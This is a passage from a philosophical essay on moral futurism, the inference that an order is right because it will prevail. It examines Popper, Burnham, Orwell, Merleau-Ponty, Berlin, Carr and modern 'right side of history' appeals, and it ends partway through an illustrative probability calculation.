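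Popper had argued more generally, in the first volume of *The Open Society*, that nobody can shift responsibility for moral decisions onto God, nature, society or history: "Whatever authority we may accept, it is we who accept it." In a passage that *karl popper on scientific ethics* (2010) reprints, he suggested that people are drawn to a "scientific" ethics partly because they hope a theory can relieve them of some of their responsibilities. He imagined a code of norms with an index, in which anyone faced with a hard decision could look up the answer. He thought the idea absurd, and added that such a code would destroy personal responsibility and therefore ethics. Using a forecast of who will win as a moral standard would be a very simple version of such a code.

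Popper thought that Marx's condemnation of capitalism was fundamentally moral and that Marx had not taken his morality from a forecast. In Popper's account, Marx hated the system because workers had to sell themselves on the market and wealth gave their employers power over them, which made it resemble slavery. Popper's example is Marx's attack on Joseph Townsend, a clergyman who had praised hunger as the most natural motive for work. Townsend thought it seemed a law of nature that the poor should be improvident, so that there would always be someone to do the most ignoble jobs. Marx called him a "delicate priestly sycophant", and his contempt did not depend on whether hunger was about to disappear.

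At the end of the chapter Popper wrote that "scientific" Marxism was dead, but that its feeling of social responsibility and its love of freedom must survive. This only makes sense if a socialist can keep Marx's moral decision after giving up his forecast. The decision then has to rest on what capitalism does to people.

### Whether Popper can call the futurist wrong

Popper's argument relies on critical dualism, his view that norms cannot be derived from facts. Jeremy Waldron's essay *Making Sense of Critical Dualism* explains that this applies to law-like facts as well as particular ones, which matters because historicists claim to have found laws. Even if someone proved a law that a revolution will come, that would not logically commit anyone to joining it.

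Waldron adds that it is for us to decide what to do about any fact, "to alter it if it is alterable", or to oppose others who want to alter it. If the revolution is unstoppable, there is nothing to alter and nobody to oppose, so it is unclear what this leaves us to decide. But the futurist wants people to approve of the revolution as well as put up with it, and they can withhold approval from things they cannot prevent. Parents don't come to think well of a child's illness when the doctors say it is incurable. So Popper needs a doctrine about judging facts as well as one about acting on them.

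Popper faces another difficulty if norms rest only on decisions. A futurist can then adopt the principle of backing whoever will win, just as Popper adopted the principle of reducing avoidable suffering, without claiming to deduce it from the forecast. It is unclear how Popper could answer him.

On one reading, Popper could not say very much. Buráň (2020), in *Proč chápat Popperův kritický dualismus decisionisticky* ("Why Popper's Critical Dualism Should Be Understood Decisionistically"), argues that Popper was a decisionist in 1945, someone who thinks that people choose their ultimate ends without rational grounds and can argue rationally only about the means. Buráň quotes Popper's remark that some people like to see others burnt at the stake and some do not, and that analysing the consequences of a decision does not make it rational. Popper also wrote that totalitarianism is not simply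 amoral, because it is the morality of the closed society. In a lecture he gave in New Zealand while working on the book, he counted totalitarianism and racism among the "religions", meaning answers to the question of how we ought to act.

Jeremy Shearmur, who was Popper's assistant for years, reads him as an objectivist instead. In Shearmur's reading, there are correct moral standards, and people can get closer to them by finding their mistakes, although they can never be certain that they have reached them. Buráň thinks this fits what Popper wrote from about 1960 onwards, and that Popper changed his mind without admitting it. Buráň has good evidence, since Shearmur himself concedes that his reading conflicts with some of the notes to *The Open Society*.

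A decisionist can still criticise a principle. Buráň, who draws partly on the legal theorist Christoph von Mettenheim, lists several ways to do it, and all of them can be tried on the man who has decided to back winners:

- A critic can look for inconsistency. If he admires people who hid fugitives from a regime that everyone expected to last, he is admiring people who broke his principle.
- A critic can point out unintended consequences. If everyone backs the expected winner, a tyrant needs only to convince people that he is going to win.
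- A critic can show that nobody could carry the principle out. Until he picks a date, it tells him to support the republic and the king at once.

A man has an answer to all of these if he picks a date, despises the people who hid the fugitives and accepts the tyrant. According to the decisionist, the man's opponents can then only appeal to his feelings or fight him.

Buráň doesn't regard this as a serious loss. He argues that oppressive ideologies depend on moral certainty, and that anyone who believes in a single right answer to social problems carries the seed of totalitarianism. He mentions Arnold Brecht, a German official and decisionist who openly opposed Hitler's takeover and was imprisoned for it. Brecht's example shows that people can resist without proof that they are right, but it doesn't show that decisionism protects against tyranny, because Carl Schmitt, the jurist most closely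 associated with the term, joined the Nazi party in 1933. A doctrine's political effects are also weak evidence of whether it is true.

Popper was not satisfied with decisionism. According to von Mettenheim, he believed that relativism leads to Nietzsche and Hitler. In 1961 he wrote "Facts, Standards, and Truth", which he published as an addendum to the next edition of *The Open Society*. Critical Rationalism summarises the main change as a move from speaking of facts and decisions to speaking of propositions and proposals, which Popper made to stress that people can discuss both rationally. Scientists have no infallible test of truth, but they can still discover that a theory is false. He thought that people learn about moral standards in a similar way, by trial and error, guided by an intuition of right and wrong that they cannot do without but that often leads them badly astray.

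Popper kept one difference between facts and standards. People create traffic rules by adopting them, but scientists do not create a fact by adopting a hypothesis. The people of the future will create their own standards in the same way, but a futurist cannot infer that those standards will be right, because adopting a standard only makes it a rule that people follow. If a future parliament brings back slavery, slavery will be legal, and anyone can still ask whether the law is decent. Popper held that people can ask this about any fact, "and more especially" a fact they may be able to change. The phrase implies that they can also ask it about facts they cannot change, which repairs the gap in Waldron's wording. People cannot use a fact to judge a standard, so a movement's victory is another fact for them to judge and does not show that the movement's standards are right.

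The addendum therefore allows Popper to say, but not to prove, that the man who backs winners is mistaken even if everyone agrees with him. Popper's example of moral progress is the discovery that some practice causes suffering. Buráň objects that this discovery changes people's norms only if they already accept that they should not cause suffering. Buráň is right about the logic, and Popper admitted as much when he wrote that "you cannot force anybody by arguments to take arguments seriously".

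Critical dualism is enough to answer people who say that the forecast proves their case, as the historicists Popper had in mind did. This holds whether norms are decisions or discoveries. But Popper has to rely on a moral standard that his opponent may not share when he argues against someone who simply chooses to side with whoever will win. Neither argument refutes the direction claim or the evidence claim, because the people who make those claims already have a standard that doesn't depend on who wins.

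### Popper's eight weeks as a communist

Popper had felt the force of the argument himself. In a 1991 lecture, *Against What May Be Called the Cynical Interpretation of History* (also in the collection *All Life is Problem Solving*, 1999), he recalled that at sixteen he had believed for about eight weeks that Marx had scientifically proved the coming of socialism. He summarised the proof as follows. The workers are the great majority and can stop production, so once they organise they are bound to win, and then there will be only one class, with no rulers and no wars.

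Popper had noticed that the communists often lied. But if socialism had to come, it seemed criminal to fight it, and everyone had a duty to help it come with as little resistance as possible. He also described a cruder version of this argument, in which anyone who resisted was responsible for the people who had to die in the revolution.

The young Popper expected socialism to bring freedom and peace, believed that nothing could stop it, and concluded that resistance would only add to the dead. He does not seem to have thought, as the standard claim has it, that socialism was good because it would win. His reasoning loses most of its force if the inevitable outcome is bad. If slavery were certain to return, nobody would have a duty to hurry it along, although there might be a case for not wasting lives in hopeless battles. So he was relying on an ordinary moral belief about socialism as well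 as the claim that resistance was futile. The supposed certainty of the forecast made that belief so strong that it overrode what he thought about lying.

Then the police shot several of Popper's young companions at a demonstration. He asked himself whether he had ever examined the proof, and whether he could take responsibility for encouraging others to risk their lives for it. He realised that he had mostly relied on other people's approval of it, and that they had relied on the approval of others, including him. The proof also had a gap, because Marx had asked in 1847 whether a new ruling class might arise after the revolution and had answered only "No". Popper thought that the party leaders were already becoming that class.

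At sixteen, Popper escaped Marxism by doubting its forecast. He seems not to have questioned then the inference from "it must come" to "I must help", which he attacked in *The Open Society* more than twenty years later. People who never doubted the forecast could stay loyal for much longer. Popper's example was the physicist Andrei Sakharov, later a famous dissident, who in Popper's account believed in the Marxist proof until he was about forty and built hydrogen bombs for the Soviet government.

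### Popper's separate attack on the prediction

Popper argued against historical forecasting in *The Poverty of Historicism*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that *The Open Society* began as a chapter of that book, which may be one reason people confuse this argument with his argument against moral futurism. The case against forecasting, if it succeeds, shows that a moral futurist cannot know which order to approve of, but not that she would be wrong to approve of it if she knew.

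In *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*, a talk he gave in Amsterdam in 1948, Popper called historicism a relic of ancient superstition, although its followers usually think it new and scientific. He objected to unconditional prophecies about where society is going, but not to conditional predictions, such as that prices will rise if a government prints too much money. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead only because the solar system repeats itself and very little from outside disturbs it, neither of which is true of human societies.

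Popper's best-known argument is that nobody can foresee a future shaped by discoveries people have yet to make. He backed it with the more general claim that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

Popper also argued that trends are not laws. A law holds wherever its conditions hold, whereas a trend occurs during a particular period and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. World population has grown for centuries, but only because births kept outnumbering deaths. Popper warned that a trend that has persisted for hundreds of years may change within a decade, and he thought historicists forgot to ask what their trends depended on. This objection applies to the direction claim when someone supports it by pointing to a long history of improvement.

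Popper also described how a prediction can change the event it predicts, and called this the Oedipus effect. In the Greek story, Oedipus's father hears a prophecy that his son will kill him, so he abandons the boy as a baby. As a result, Oedipus does not recognise his father when they meet, and kills him. A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. If everyone believes a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, investors will sell on the third day and prices will fall a day early. The Oedipus effect weakens the futility claim most, because opponents who believe that claim may give up and so help the change along, as with the columnist and the identity cards.

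Public forecasts can be accurate despite the Oedipus effect. Herbert Simon showed this for elections in 1954, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a similar result that year. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters would support identity cards in a referendum if nobody published a poll, and that a published poll adds a fifth of a point to the vote for each point it is above 50. If the pollsters publish 60, the vote will be 62, but if they publish 62.5, the vote will match their forecast. Simon proved that there is always at least one accurate figure to publish, as long as the vote changes continuously with the published figure.

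A moral futurist should not take much comfort from Simon's proof. Publishing the forecast added the last 2.5 points of that vote. If voters react more sharply, there can be several self-confirming forecasts, some above 50 percent and some below, so the pollsters could correctly predict either a win or a loss.

The argument about knowledge also faces a serious objection. Macdonald (1995), in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism*, cites a defence of social prediction by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger that relies on predicting the type of future knowledge. People can often foresee that someone will make a certain kind of discovery without knowing what it will be. In 1940 a physicist could reasonably expect that somebody would learn how to run a nuclear chain reaction, even if he had no idea how. Many forecasts need only this kind of foresight. Marx's theory requires that people keep finding ways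 to produce more with less labour, but nobody has to describe the machines in advance.

The objection succeeds against Popper's argument as a general ban on large-scale forecasts, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants certainty. As Macdonald reports it, G. A. Cohen's version of Marx's theory is only that societies tend to develop their productive powers in normal conditions, so a meteor that wiped out humanity would not refute it. This is a conditional prediction, of the sort Popper allowed. A young communist deciding whether to accept the party's lies needs to know that conditions will stay normal, and he cannot learn that from the theory.

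Macdonald also questions the politics that Popper drew from this. Popper thought that since nobody can foresee the results of rebuilding a whole society, people should make small reforms that they can reverse. Macdonald first read *The Poverty of Historicism* during apartheid in South Africa, among people who dismissed it because of this advice, and he thinks their attitude had considerable merit. He points out that uncertainty alone does not favour small changes, since someone who cares more about gaining happiness than about avoiding pain might reasonably gamble on a revolution. Popper reaches his conclusion only because he also holds that avoiding pain matters more, so he too needs a moral premise to get from a fact about the future to advice.

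Some critics have accused Popper of making prophecies of his own. The National Interest's *Popper's Return Engagement* claims that he plainly saw the open society as mankind's common destiny, and *Nature, history and politics in the open society* mentions critics who found a foretold historical plot in his work. Popper denied this. In the 1991 lecture he described himself as an optimist who knows nothing about the future, and said that his optimism was only about the present. Even if the critics are right, they show at most that he thought history was heading toward the open society, not that he thought this made it right. The open society was losing when he decided to write his book about it in March 1938, as Hitler marched into Austria, and he did not think any worse of the open society for that.

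## Appeals to the coming order between 1940 and 1961

Between 1940 and 1961, several well-known writers defended political judgements by appealing to the future they expected. Enough time has passed that we can compare their forecasts with what happened. We can also ask whether a correct forecast would have justified the judgement.

### Anne Morrow Lindbergh's wave

In October 1940, German planes were bombing London and the United States was still neutral. Charles Lindbergh, the first person to fly alone across the Atlantic, was campaigning on the radio to keep it neutral. His wife, Anne Morrow Lindbergh, a successful author, had kept her opinions to herself until then. TIME's *Mrs. Lindbergh Speaks Out* reported the publication of her short book *The Wave of the Future*.

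Lindbergh wrote that the war was less a fight between good and evil than one between the forces of the past and future. She thought the leaders of Germany, Italy and Russia had felt a great change coming and had learned to use it, though often badly. Her main image was a huge breaker rolling towards a child on a beach. The child can't fight the wave or outrun it, so she has to dive in or leap with it. Lindbergh asked Americans to stay out of the war and put their energy into reform at home, so that they could meet the change peacefully and in their own way.

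Lindbergh denied approving of the dictators. She wrote that their crimes were "scum on the wave of the future", but that the wave itself might be a new and perhaps good idea of humanity emerging in horrible forms. She compared it with the French Revolution, whose massacres people still condemned without wanting the old monarchy back. President Roosevelt was not persuaded, and in his January 1941 inaugural address he mocked people who believed that tyranny was the wave of the future and freedom an ebbing tide. Later that year, Lindbergh explained in *The Atlantic* that by the wave she had meant only humanity's adjustment to an age of science and machines, not fascism or communism.

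Lindbergh did not hold the standard claim, since she thought much of what was coming was evil and much of what was passing was good. She held the direction claim hesitantly and the futility claim firmly, and her advice depended on the futility claim. But her comparison doesn't suit a war, because a wave breaks whatever the child does, while the result of the war depended a great deal on whether Americans fought in it. They entered it in December 1941, and within four years Germany and Italy had both been defeated.

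Her prediction is harder to check because it was vague. If the wave was only the machine age, it arrived, and would have under almost any outcome of the war. But then it gave Americans no reason to stay neutral, because they could adjust to machines and fight Germany at the same time. *Individual Isolationists*, an unsigned profile, describes the book as one she would come to regret.

### Burnham's forecasts and Orwell's diagnosis

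James Burnham made forecasts that were much easier to get wrong. He taught philosophy in New York and had recently left the movement that followed Leon Trotsky, Stalin's exiled rival. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), Burnham argued that capitalism was finished but that socialism, meaning a free, classless and international society, would not replace it. Power was passing to the managers, by whom he meant production executives, engineers, administrators and propaganda specialists, together with their allies in the bureaucracy and the army. They would control industry through the state, without needing to own it.

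Burnham expected three "super-states" to divide the world, built around the industrial regions of the United States, Germany and Japan. Russia, which had gone furthest towards rule by managers, would split, with its western half drawn towards Europe and its eastern half towards Asia. He thought that France's surrender in June 1940 had united the European continent "irreversibly", and that any attempt to divide it again would collapse within twenty months. He doubted that India or any other colony would win more than nominal independence. His evidence for Germany's future was mostly its success so far. It had ended unemployment, expanded its territory, fought better than its enemies and inspired fanatical loyalty, and he argued that none of this was typical of a society in decline.

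He insisted that he was making no moral judgement, and wrote that his interests and hopes conflicted with his conclusions. But he also wrote that there was no historical law that justice would win, because there was always the question of "whose manners and whose justice". He argued that a rising class has to break through the old moral codes, so its members look like monsters to the old society. If they win, they "take care in due time of manners and morals".

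In May 1946 the magazine *Polemic* published *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, a reply by the English writer George Orwell. Orwell thought Burnham's theory was a plausible account of what had been happening, especially in Russia. Global Policy's *James Burnham’s managerialism eighty years later* agrees with him on this, accepting Burnham's definition of socialism as reasonable and his finding that the Soviet Union was neither classless, free nor internationalist. But Orwell noticed that Burnham's predictions had turned out wrong wherever they could be checked against events. He collected them from Burnham's book and his articles in *Partisan Review*, and worked out when Burnham had written each one.

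| Burnham's forecast | When he made it | The situation then | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany will win the war | 1940 | Germany had just conquered France | Germany surrendered in May 1945 |
| Germany and Japan will remain the centres of great powers | 1940 | Both were expanding | The Allies defeated and occupied both |
| Germany will not attack Russia until it has beaten Britain | 1940, and again in 1941 | The Nazi-Soviet pact was in force | Germany invaded in June 1941, with Britain undefeated |
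| Russia will be defeated and break apart | 1940; by late 1941 he wrote as if it had begun | By late 1941, German troops were in the suburbs of Moscow | Russia held out and took Berlin |
| Russia will join with Japan to save it from total defeat | Early 1944 | The two had just signed a new treaty | Russia declared war on Japan in August 1945 |
| Russia will conquer the whole of Eurasia | Winter of 1944–45 | Soviet armies were advancing fast through eastern Europe | Western Europe, India and Japan stayed outside Soviet control |

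Burnham was a little more careful than Orwell's list suggests. He called a German military victory only "likely", and argued that Europe would stay united even if Germany lost and Hitler fell. That wider forecast also failed. Twenty months after Germany's surrender, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway were governing themselves, with their own borders and currencies. India became independent in August 1947. Burnham had also called mass unemployment an inescapable feature of capitalism, but it largely disappeared from the richer capitalist countries for a generation after the war.

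He deserves some credit for leaving his text unchanged after Germany invaded Russia. He explained in a note that a theory is better tested by what it makes clear in advance than by how easily its author can doctor it afterwards. He then admitted an error in his "time schedule" but took the invasion as confirmation of everything else.

Orwell was mainly interested in the dates of Burnham's predictions. Each time, Burnham had predicted that whatever was happening would continue, so within five years he predicted first that Germany would dominate Russia and then that Russia would dominate Germany. Orwell called this habit a "major mental disease", rooted partly in cowardice and partly in the worship of power. Popper had accused futurists of cowardice the year before. Orwell argued that a person who admires power sees whoever is winning as invincible, and so assumes that if the Germans have taken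 Tobruk, they are bound to take Cairo. Such a person also expects everything to happen faster than it does, because he underestimates how much of the old order survives in the new one.

The pattern in the dates is real, but it doesn't show that admiration caused it. People who dread a winner also tend to think he will keep winning. Orwell admitted this about English intellectuals, whose morale he thought was worse because they could better imagine the years of war ahead. The other evidence he offered was mostly conjecture. He had no poll or count to cite, but he was sure that a poll in 1940 would have found more intelligent people expecting a German victory, and that hostile references to Nazism in the left-wing press dipped in the years when Germany was ahead.

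In his essay "Lenin's Heir", Burnham described Stalin's banquets during the siege of Leningrad and remarked that people ordinarily attribute the deliberate starving of millions only to gods. Orwell took this for awe and concluded that Burnham had transferred his sympathy from Germany to Russia. Burnham may have been fascinated by Stalin's power, but Orwell was probably wrong about his sympathy. In 1947 Burnham published *The Struggle for the World*, which urged the United States to lead a campaign against Soviet communism.

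Orwell wrote that the failed predictions "do not disprove" Burnham's theory, although they help explain why Burnham held it. He separately objected to the passage about manners and morals, which he thought implied that anything can become right if the dominant class wills it. That would be moral positivism, and it would also be moral futurism if it applied to a class that had yet to win. Burnham could reply that he was only describing how victors rewrite moral codes, which they often do, without calling the new code right.

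Orwell answered that society can survive only if some rules of conduct hold, so the crimes of the Nazis were bound to lead to disaster. He thought anyone should have seen from the start that Nazism could produce no "good or stable result". This argument is risky because it ties a regime's goodness to its stability. Admiring Hitler would have been wrong even if he had died in power at eighty. But if wicked regimes always destroy themselves, a regime's survival starts to look like evidence in its favour, which is close to the view Orwell was attacking.

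Orwell's forecasts were also mixed. He called capitalism "obviously doomed", but it still exists many decades after his death. He also predicted that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish, and it collapsed 45 years later. He had a better argument against Burnham, who inferred that free and equal societies were impossible because none had ever existed. The same reasoning, Orwell wrote, would have ruled out aeroplanes in 1900.

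### Merleau-Ponty on guilt and hindsight

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued in *Humanism and Terror* (1947) that the future is open, so no one can foretell the winner, and that this is why history can make people guilty of things they never intended. His main case was Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik who had opposed Stalin's forced collectivisation of farming and was shot after a trial in Moscow in 1938. At the trial, Bukharin accepted political responsibility for a conspiracy against the Soviet state but denied spying or plotting to murder Lenin.

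Merleau-Ponty wanted to understand how an honest revolutionary like Bukharin could call himself a traitor. He did not ask whether Bukharin had really led an organised opposition or whether the state had needed to kill him. He argued that with a war approaching, opposition to the government would have weakened the country and helped its enemies, whatever the opponents intended. He thought that in politics an action's effect on other people matters more than the intention behind it.

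The general principle is more reasonable than the example. A political leader gambles with other people's lives, and nobody can tell him in advance how it will turn out. As The New York Review of Books summarises the view, noble intentions may set back human progress, and a person with a good conscience may still be guilty. The Harvard Crimson, in a 1970 review, stresses that on this view people remain responsible even when something they relied on fails them. We judge ordinary cases in a similar way. A drunk driver who kills a child is guilty of something that an equally drunk driver who gets home safely is not, although the only difference is that a child stepped into the road. Philosophers later named this problem moral luck.

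Merleau-Ponty supported his argument by comparing the Moscow trials with France's trials of wartime collaborators, which made French readers uncomfortable. In the summer of 1940, with the army collapsed and Britain seemingly about to give in, a French official might have sincerely believed that working with the Germans would spare his district something worse. Four years later, with Germany losing, a French court could try him as a traitor. The new government had created an offence called "national unworthiness", partly to punish conduct that had been legal under the wartime regime. The official could not save himself by proving that he had meant well or that his forecast had been reasonable at the time. Merleau-Ponty thought that readers who approved of these trials could not dismiss the reasoning behind the Moscow ones.

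An obvious objection is that this makes guilt depend on who wins. If Germany had won, the official would have been a far-sighted patriot, and Resistance members would have been criminals who got hostages killed for nothing.

Merleau-Ponty accepted part of this. He thought political life was tragic in this way, and that people are tempted to believe they are moving with history, only to find that it was going elsewhere. But he thought the official had done more than make a bad forecast. The result was still undecided in 1940, so by treating Germany's victory as settled, the official helped to bring it about. Members of the Resistance couldn't prove they would win either, and Merleau-Ponty admired them for acting without proof. O'Neill, who translated the book into English, emphasises that Merleau-Ponty opposed historical fatalism as much as senseless violence.

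This is a good reply to anyone who excuses collaboration as realism. But it makes the official guilty because of what he did in 1940, and he would still be guilty if Germany had won. The same is true if he handed over Jewish families for deportation, which is a crime because of what happened to them. Judging people by results is different from judging them by who won, and Merleau-Ponty's comparison depends on treating the two as the same. In the case of the drunk driver, we can see that the child's death is bad without knowing who won.

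Merleau-Ponty also drew an answer from Marxism. He thought revolutionary violence could be justified only if it led to a society in which people recognised one another as human beings. This test does not depend on who wins, so he moves from the standard claim towards the direction claim. By 1947 he was no longer sure that the Soviet Union passed the test. He wrote that one could be neither an anti-communist nor a communist, and proposed to wait and see. He gave up that position in *Adventures of the Dialectic* (1955), after reports of the Soviet labour camps and the outbreak of the Korean War.

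*Once again about the Notion of Political Responsibility in Humanism and Terror*, a paper in a Peruvian philosophy journal, rejects the argument. It denies that an act can count as treason regardless of the person's intentions, and that people can be guilty of results they could not foresee or that were the opposite of what they wanted. The second denial is perhaps too sweeping, because people can be to blame for a reckless gamble even if they could not foresee exactly how it would go wrong. A more basic problem in Bukharin's case is that the Soviet prosecutors had invented most of the crimes, so he had done very little that any outcome could make treasonous. A Soviet court annulled his conviction in 1988, so if the later verdict of history decides guilt, he was a traitor for fifty years and then stopped being one without having done anything to change it.

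### Berlin and Carr

Merleau-Ponty thought that people who meant well could still be guilty in the light of history. Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas at Oxford, was more worried that people would use history to excuse themselves. In May 1953 he gave a lecture at the London School of Economics. According to Isaiah Berlin Online, he delivered it as "History as an Alibi" and published it in 1954 as *Historical Inevitability*. The lecture honoured Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century founder of positivism, who believed that society develops through fixed stages. *John Plamenatz on ‘Historical Inevitability’* notes that Comte's English followers had paid for the lecture, and that Berlin nevertheless opened by attacking Comte.

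Berlin argued that if vast impersonal forces determine everything that happens, nobody could have acted otherwise, and it makes no sense to praise or blame anyone. A minister who signed deportation orders could say he was only the instrument of his age. Berlin claimed that people who really believed in determinism would have to give up much of their moral language, and that hardly any of them tried to, though he did not claim to prove determinism false. He also objected to the idea, which he associated with Hegel and Marx, that wisdom means seeing which way the world is going and going with it. Maar, in *A Critical Commentary on Isaiah Berlin’s Philosophy of History*, points out that Berlin's argument assumes that looking for causes in history leads to an extreme determinism, and that historians have to make moral judgements as well as record events.

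The historian E. H. Carr, a former diplomat who was writing a long history of Soviet Russia, disputed both assumptions. He had already answered Berlin in an unsigned leading article in *The Times Literary Supplement* in December 1954, and he returned to the subject in his 1961 Cambridge lectures, which the BBC broadcast and which became the book *What Is History?* Berlin and Carr continued the argument in an exchange of letters in the BBC's magazine *The Listener*, also titled "What is History?" (Berlin and Carr, 1961).

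Carr had a good answer to Berlin, which was that we can explain what someone did and still blame him for it. If an acquaintance who is always friendly greeted you one morning with a stream of abuse, you would assume that something had caused it, perhaps a quarrel at home, and you might still hold him responsible. Historians do the same when they look for the causes of a war and also criticise the people who started it. Carr added that "inevitable" means very little when historians use it of the past. He thought that events had to happen only in the sense that their causes would have had to be different for them to happen differently. Berlin could reply that a man who couldn't have acted otherwise doesn't deserve blame, and philosophers still argue about this, but Berlin had not shown that explaining an action excuses it.

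Whether moral futurism is right doesn't depend on how that dispute ends. If impersonal forces had made the Soviet famine of the early 1930s unavoidable, Stalin might not be to blame for it, but that would give nobody a reason to approve of it.

Carr was also fairly persuasive about the historian's job. He thought historians should condemn slavery rather than waste time condemning individual slave-owners, but he denied that they could judge it by a standard outside history. He compared words such as "justice" and "equality" to the printed part of a cheque, which is worth nothing until somebody fills in the rest. Each society has to decide how much equality there is to be, and for whom, and each decides differently.

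If each society gives moral ideas its own content, it is unclear how one historian's judgement could be more objective than another's. Carr answered that the standard lies in the future and emerges as history goes on. TIME's *Progress Is Necessary* quotes him as saying that only people who accept "a sense of direction in history itself" can properly write history. He believed, for example, that a historian in the 1920s could judge Bismarck, who united Germany in 1871, more objectively than one in the 1880s, and that a historian in 2000 might do better still.

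The example is convincing because the later historian knows more about the results of Bismarck's work, including two world wars. But she can still judge those wars by a standard that someone in the 1880s would have recognised, such as whether millions of people died. Carr needed to show that the standard itself improves with time. Suppose that Germany had won the Second World War and that all the historians of the year 2000 were loyal Nazis. They would know how Bismarck's work had turned out and have a very clear sense of where history was going. Carr would surely not have called their judgement more objective, but to deny that it was, he would have needed a standard that did not come from the future.

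Carr described progress as the development of human potentialities and denied that it was automatic. He did not simply equate right with immediate success, because he allowed for people who fail in their own time but contribute to some later achievement. But if the development of human potentialities is good, it is good whether or not history is heading that way, and historians can use it as a standard to criticise the victors now. Carr never reconciled this with his claim that there is no standard outside history.

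Carr did not answer Berlin's complaint about siding with the winners, and Berlin repeated it in his review of Carr's published lectures. The review's title, *Mr Carr's Big Battalions* (Berlin, 1962), alludes to the old joke that God is on the side of the big battalions. Carr preferred to explain why his opponents were so gloomy. Deutscher (1961), in a sympathetic review, quotes his remark that British historians found history full of meaning while it "seemed to be going our way", and thought such a belief heresy once it took a wrong turning. This may well be true of some of them, but it doesn't show that history has a direction, and critics could have made the same remark about Carr. In the first edition of *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), he had praised the Munich agreement, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler, as a model of peaceful change. He cut the passage from the postwar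 edition.

By 1961 Carr saw Soviet planning as part of the direction in which the world was moving. He also correctly expected Asia and Africa to count for much more in world affairs. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, nine years after he died. Someone who had approved of Soviet planning because it was coming could then have decided that free markets were coming and approved of those instead. That person would have corrected the forecast but would still be inferring that an order is right because it is coming, which would have been just as mistaken if the Soviet Union had lasted.

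## Whether the judgement of later generations is evidence of what is right

Carr thought that the standard for judging the past lies in the future. Many people who talk about the judgement of history claim only that it is evidence of what is right, because later generations see right and wrong more clearly. Popper's argument about future power does not refute that claim.

In politics the claim usually appears as an appeal to "the right side of history". In January 2022 a jury in Bristol acquitted four people of criminal damage after protesters pulled down a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston. According to spiked's *There is no right side of history* (2022), the barrister Liam Walker had urged the jurors to be on the right side of history, and the following week President Biden told Senate Democrats to do the same by supporting his voting-rights reforms.

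Prospect's *The wrongness of "the right side of history"* (2018) gathered more examples from a few weeks of headlines. Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, said the Democrats were on the wrong side of history over a government shutdown. The Democratic senator Cory Booker said the same of Trump's attorney general over marijuana, and others said it of cryptocurrency sceptics and the Cleveland Indians baseball team. The article concludes that such contradictory use makes the phrase meaningless. This goes too far, because people on both sides of most quarrels also appeal to common sense, which shows that some of them are mistaken but not that common sense is worthless.

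### Why later people might judge better

A man who sold rope to slave ships in Bristol in 1730 would have depended on the trade for his income. His neighbours would have thought it respectable, and he would probably never have heard an African describe the crossing. A Bristolian today earns nothing from the trade and can read memoirs by people who survived the crossing. She also knows that the city did not starve when Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. If the two of them disagreed about the slave trade, a stranger with no opinion would do well to trust her.

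None of a later judge's advantages comes from the date alone. Colston died in 1721, and citizens of Bristol put up his statue in 1895, some sixty years after Parliament had voted to end slavery in most of the empire. Its plaque called him "one of the most virtuous and wise sons of their city". These citizens had no money in the slave trade and could easily have found out what it involved, but they were thinking of his gifts to schools and almshouses. In 2020 another generation threw the statue into the harbour. Anyone who asks a jury to respect the judgement of later generations has to say which of these generations they mean. They might prefer the people of 2020 for having listened to the descendants of slaves, but that reason concerns how people formed their opinion, and it would have been just as good in 1895.

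Martin Luther King famously said that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends toward justice. Prospect traces the words to Theodore Parker, a minister who campaigned against slavery. Parker admitted that he could see only a little of the arc and could not calculate the rest, but wrote "I can divine it by conscience". So he inferred that slavery would end because his conscience told him it was wrong, and he could not then use its coming end as evidence that his conscience was right.

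### Green's mother and daughter

Adam Green gives the appeal a more careful form in *The Right Side of History and Higher-Order Evidence* (*Episteme*, published online in 2018). He treats it as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable a person's own judgement is. Suppose a woman adds up a restaurant bill and then discovers that she has a high fever. The fever gives her a good reason to be less sure of her total, even though it isn't evidence about the prices on the bill.

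Green's case is a mother and a daughter who disagree. To see how higher-order evidence could matter between them, suppose the disagreement is about smacking children. The mother occasionally smacked her daughter and thinks it did no harm. They have been through the arguments many times, and neither has a new one. Then the daughter says that in forty years people will think of smacking as they now think of beating a servant.

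If a mother who smacks her children believes that people in forty years will reject smacking, she still knows nothing new about what it does to children. But those people will be further removed from the practice, and she may wonder why she doesn't reject it too. All the parents she knew as a child smacked, and if she changed her mind she would have to think worse of her own mother and herself. People in forty years will not have that motive for finding smacking harmless.

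The daughter has to examine herself in the same way, because her friends all oppose smacking and she may hold a grudge. Many philosophers who write about disagreement think that when two equally well-placed people disagree, both should become less confident. The daughter wants the people of the future to break the tie, but they can do so only if they aren't just repeating what parents like her friends taught them.

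Even if the daughter's appeal to later opinion succeeds, it gives her mother no argument against smacking. The mother would be less confident that smacking is acceptable, but she could not explain to a neighbour what is wrong with it. She could also fairly ask how her daughter knows what people will think. The daughter might do better to point to Sweden, where parliament banned smacking in 1979 and people who have lived with the ban approve of it. She would not have to predict their approval, though some of them may approve only because they grew up with the ban.

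Critics usually attack appeals to the right side of history by denying that history has a direction. This objection doesn't affect the daughter, who has only claimed to know what people will think in forty years. In *Making sense of the right side of history* (*Think*, 2022), the philosopher Nicholas Smith interprets the argument so that it doesn't rely on history having a direction, and he argues that even this version fails. If he is right, giving up Hegel's view that history has a direction is not enough to save the appeal.

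The daughter's version seems too weak to settle a moral question, but it may still be some evidence. A small calculation shows what the strength of that evidence depends on.

### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose you know so little about a cause that you give it a 0.5 probability of being right. Suppose also that later generations, after thinking it over, approve of 80 in every 100 right causes and 40 in every 100 wrong ones. Out of 100 right causes and 100 wrong ones, they would approve of 120, of which 80 are right. Learning that they approve of this cause therefore raises the probability that it is right from 0.5 to 80/120, or about 0.67.

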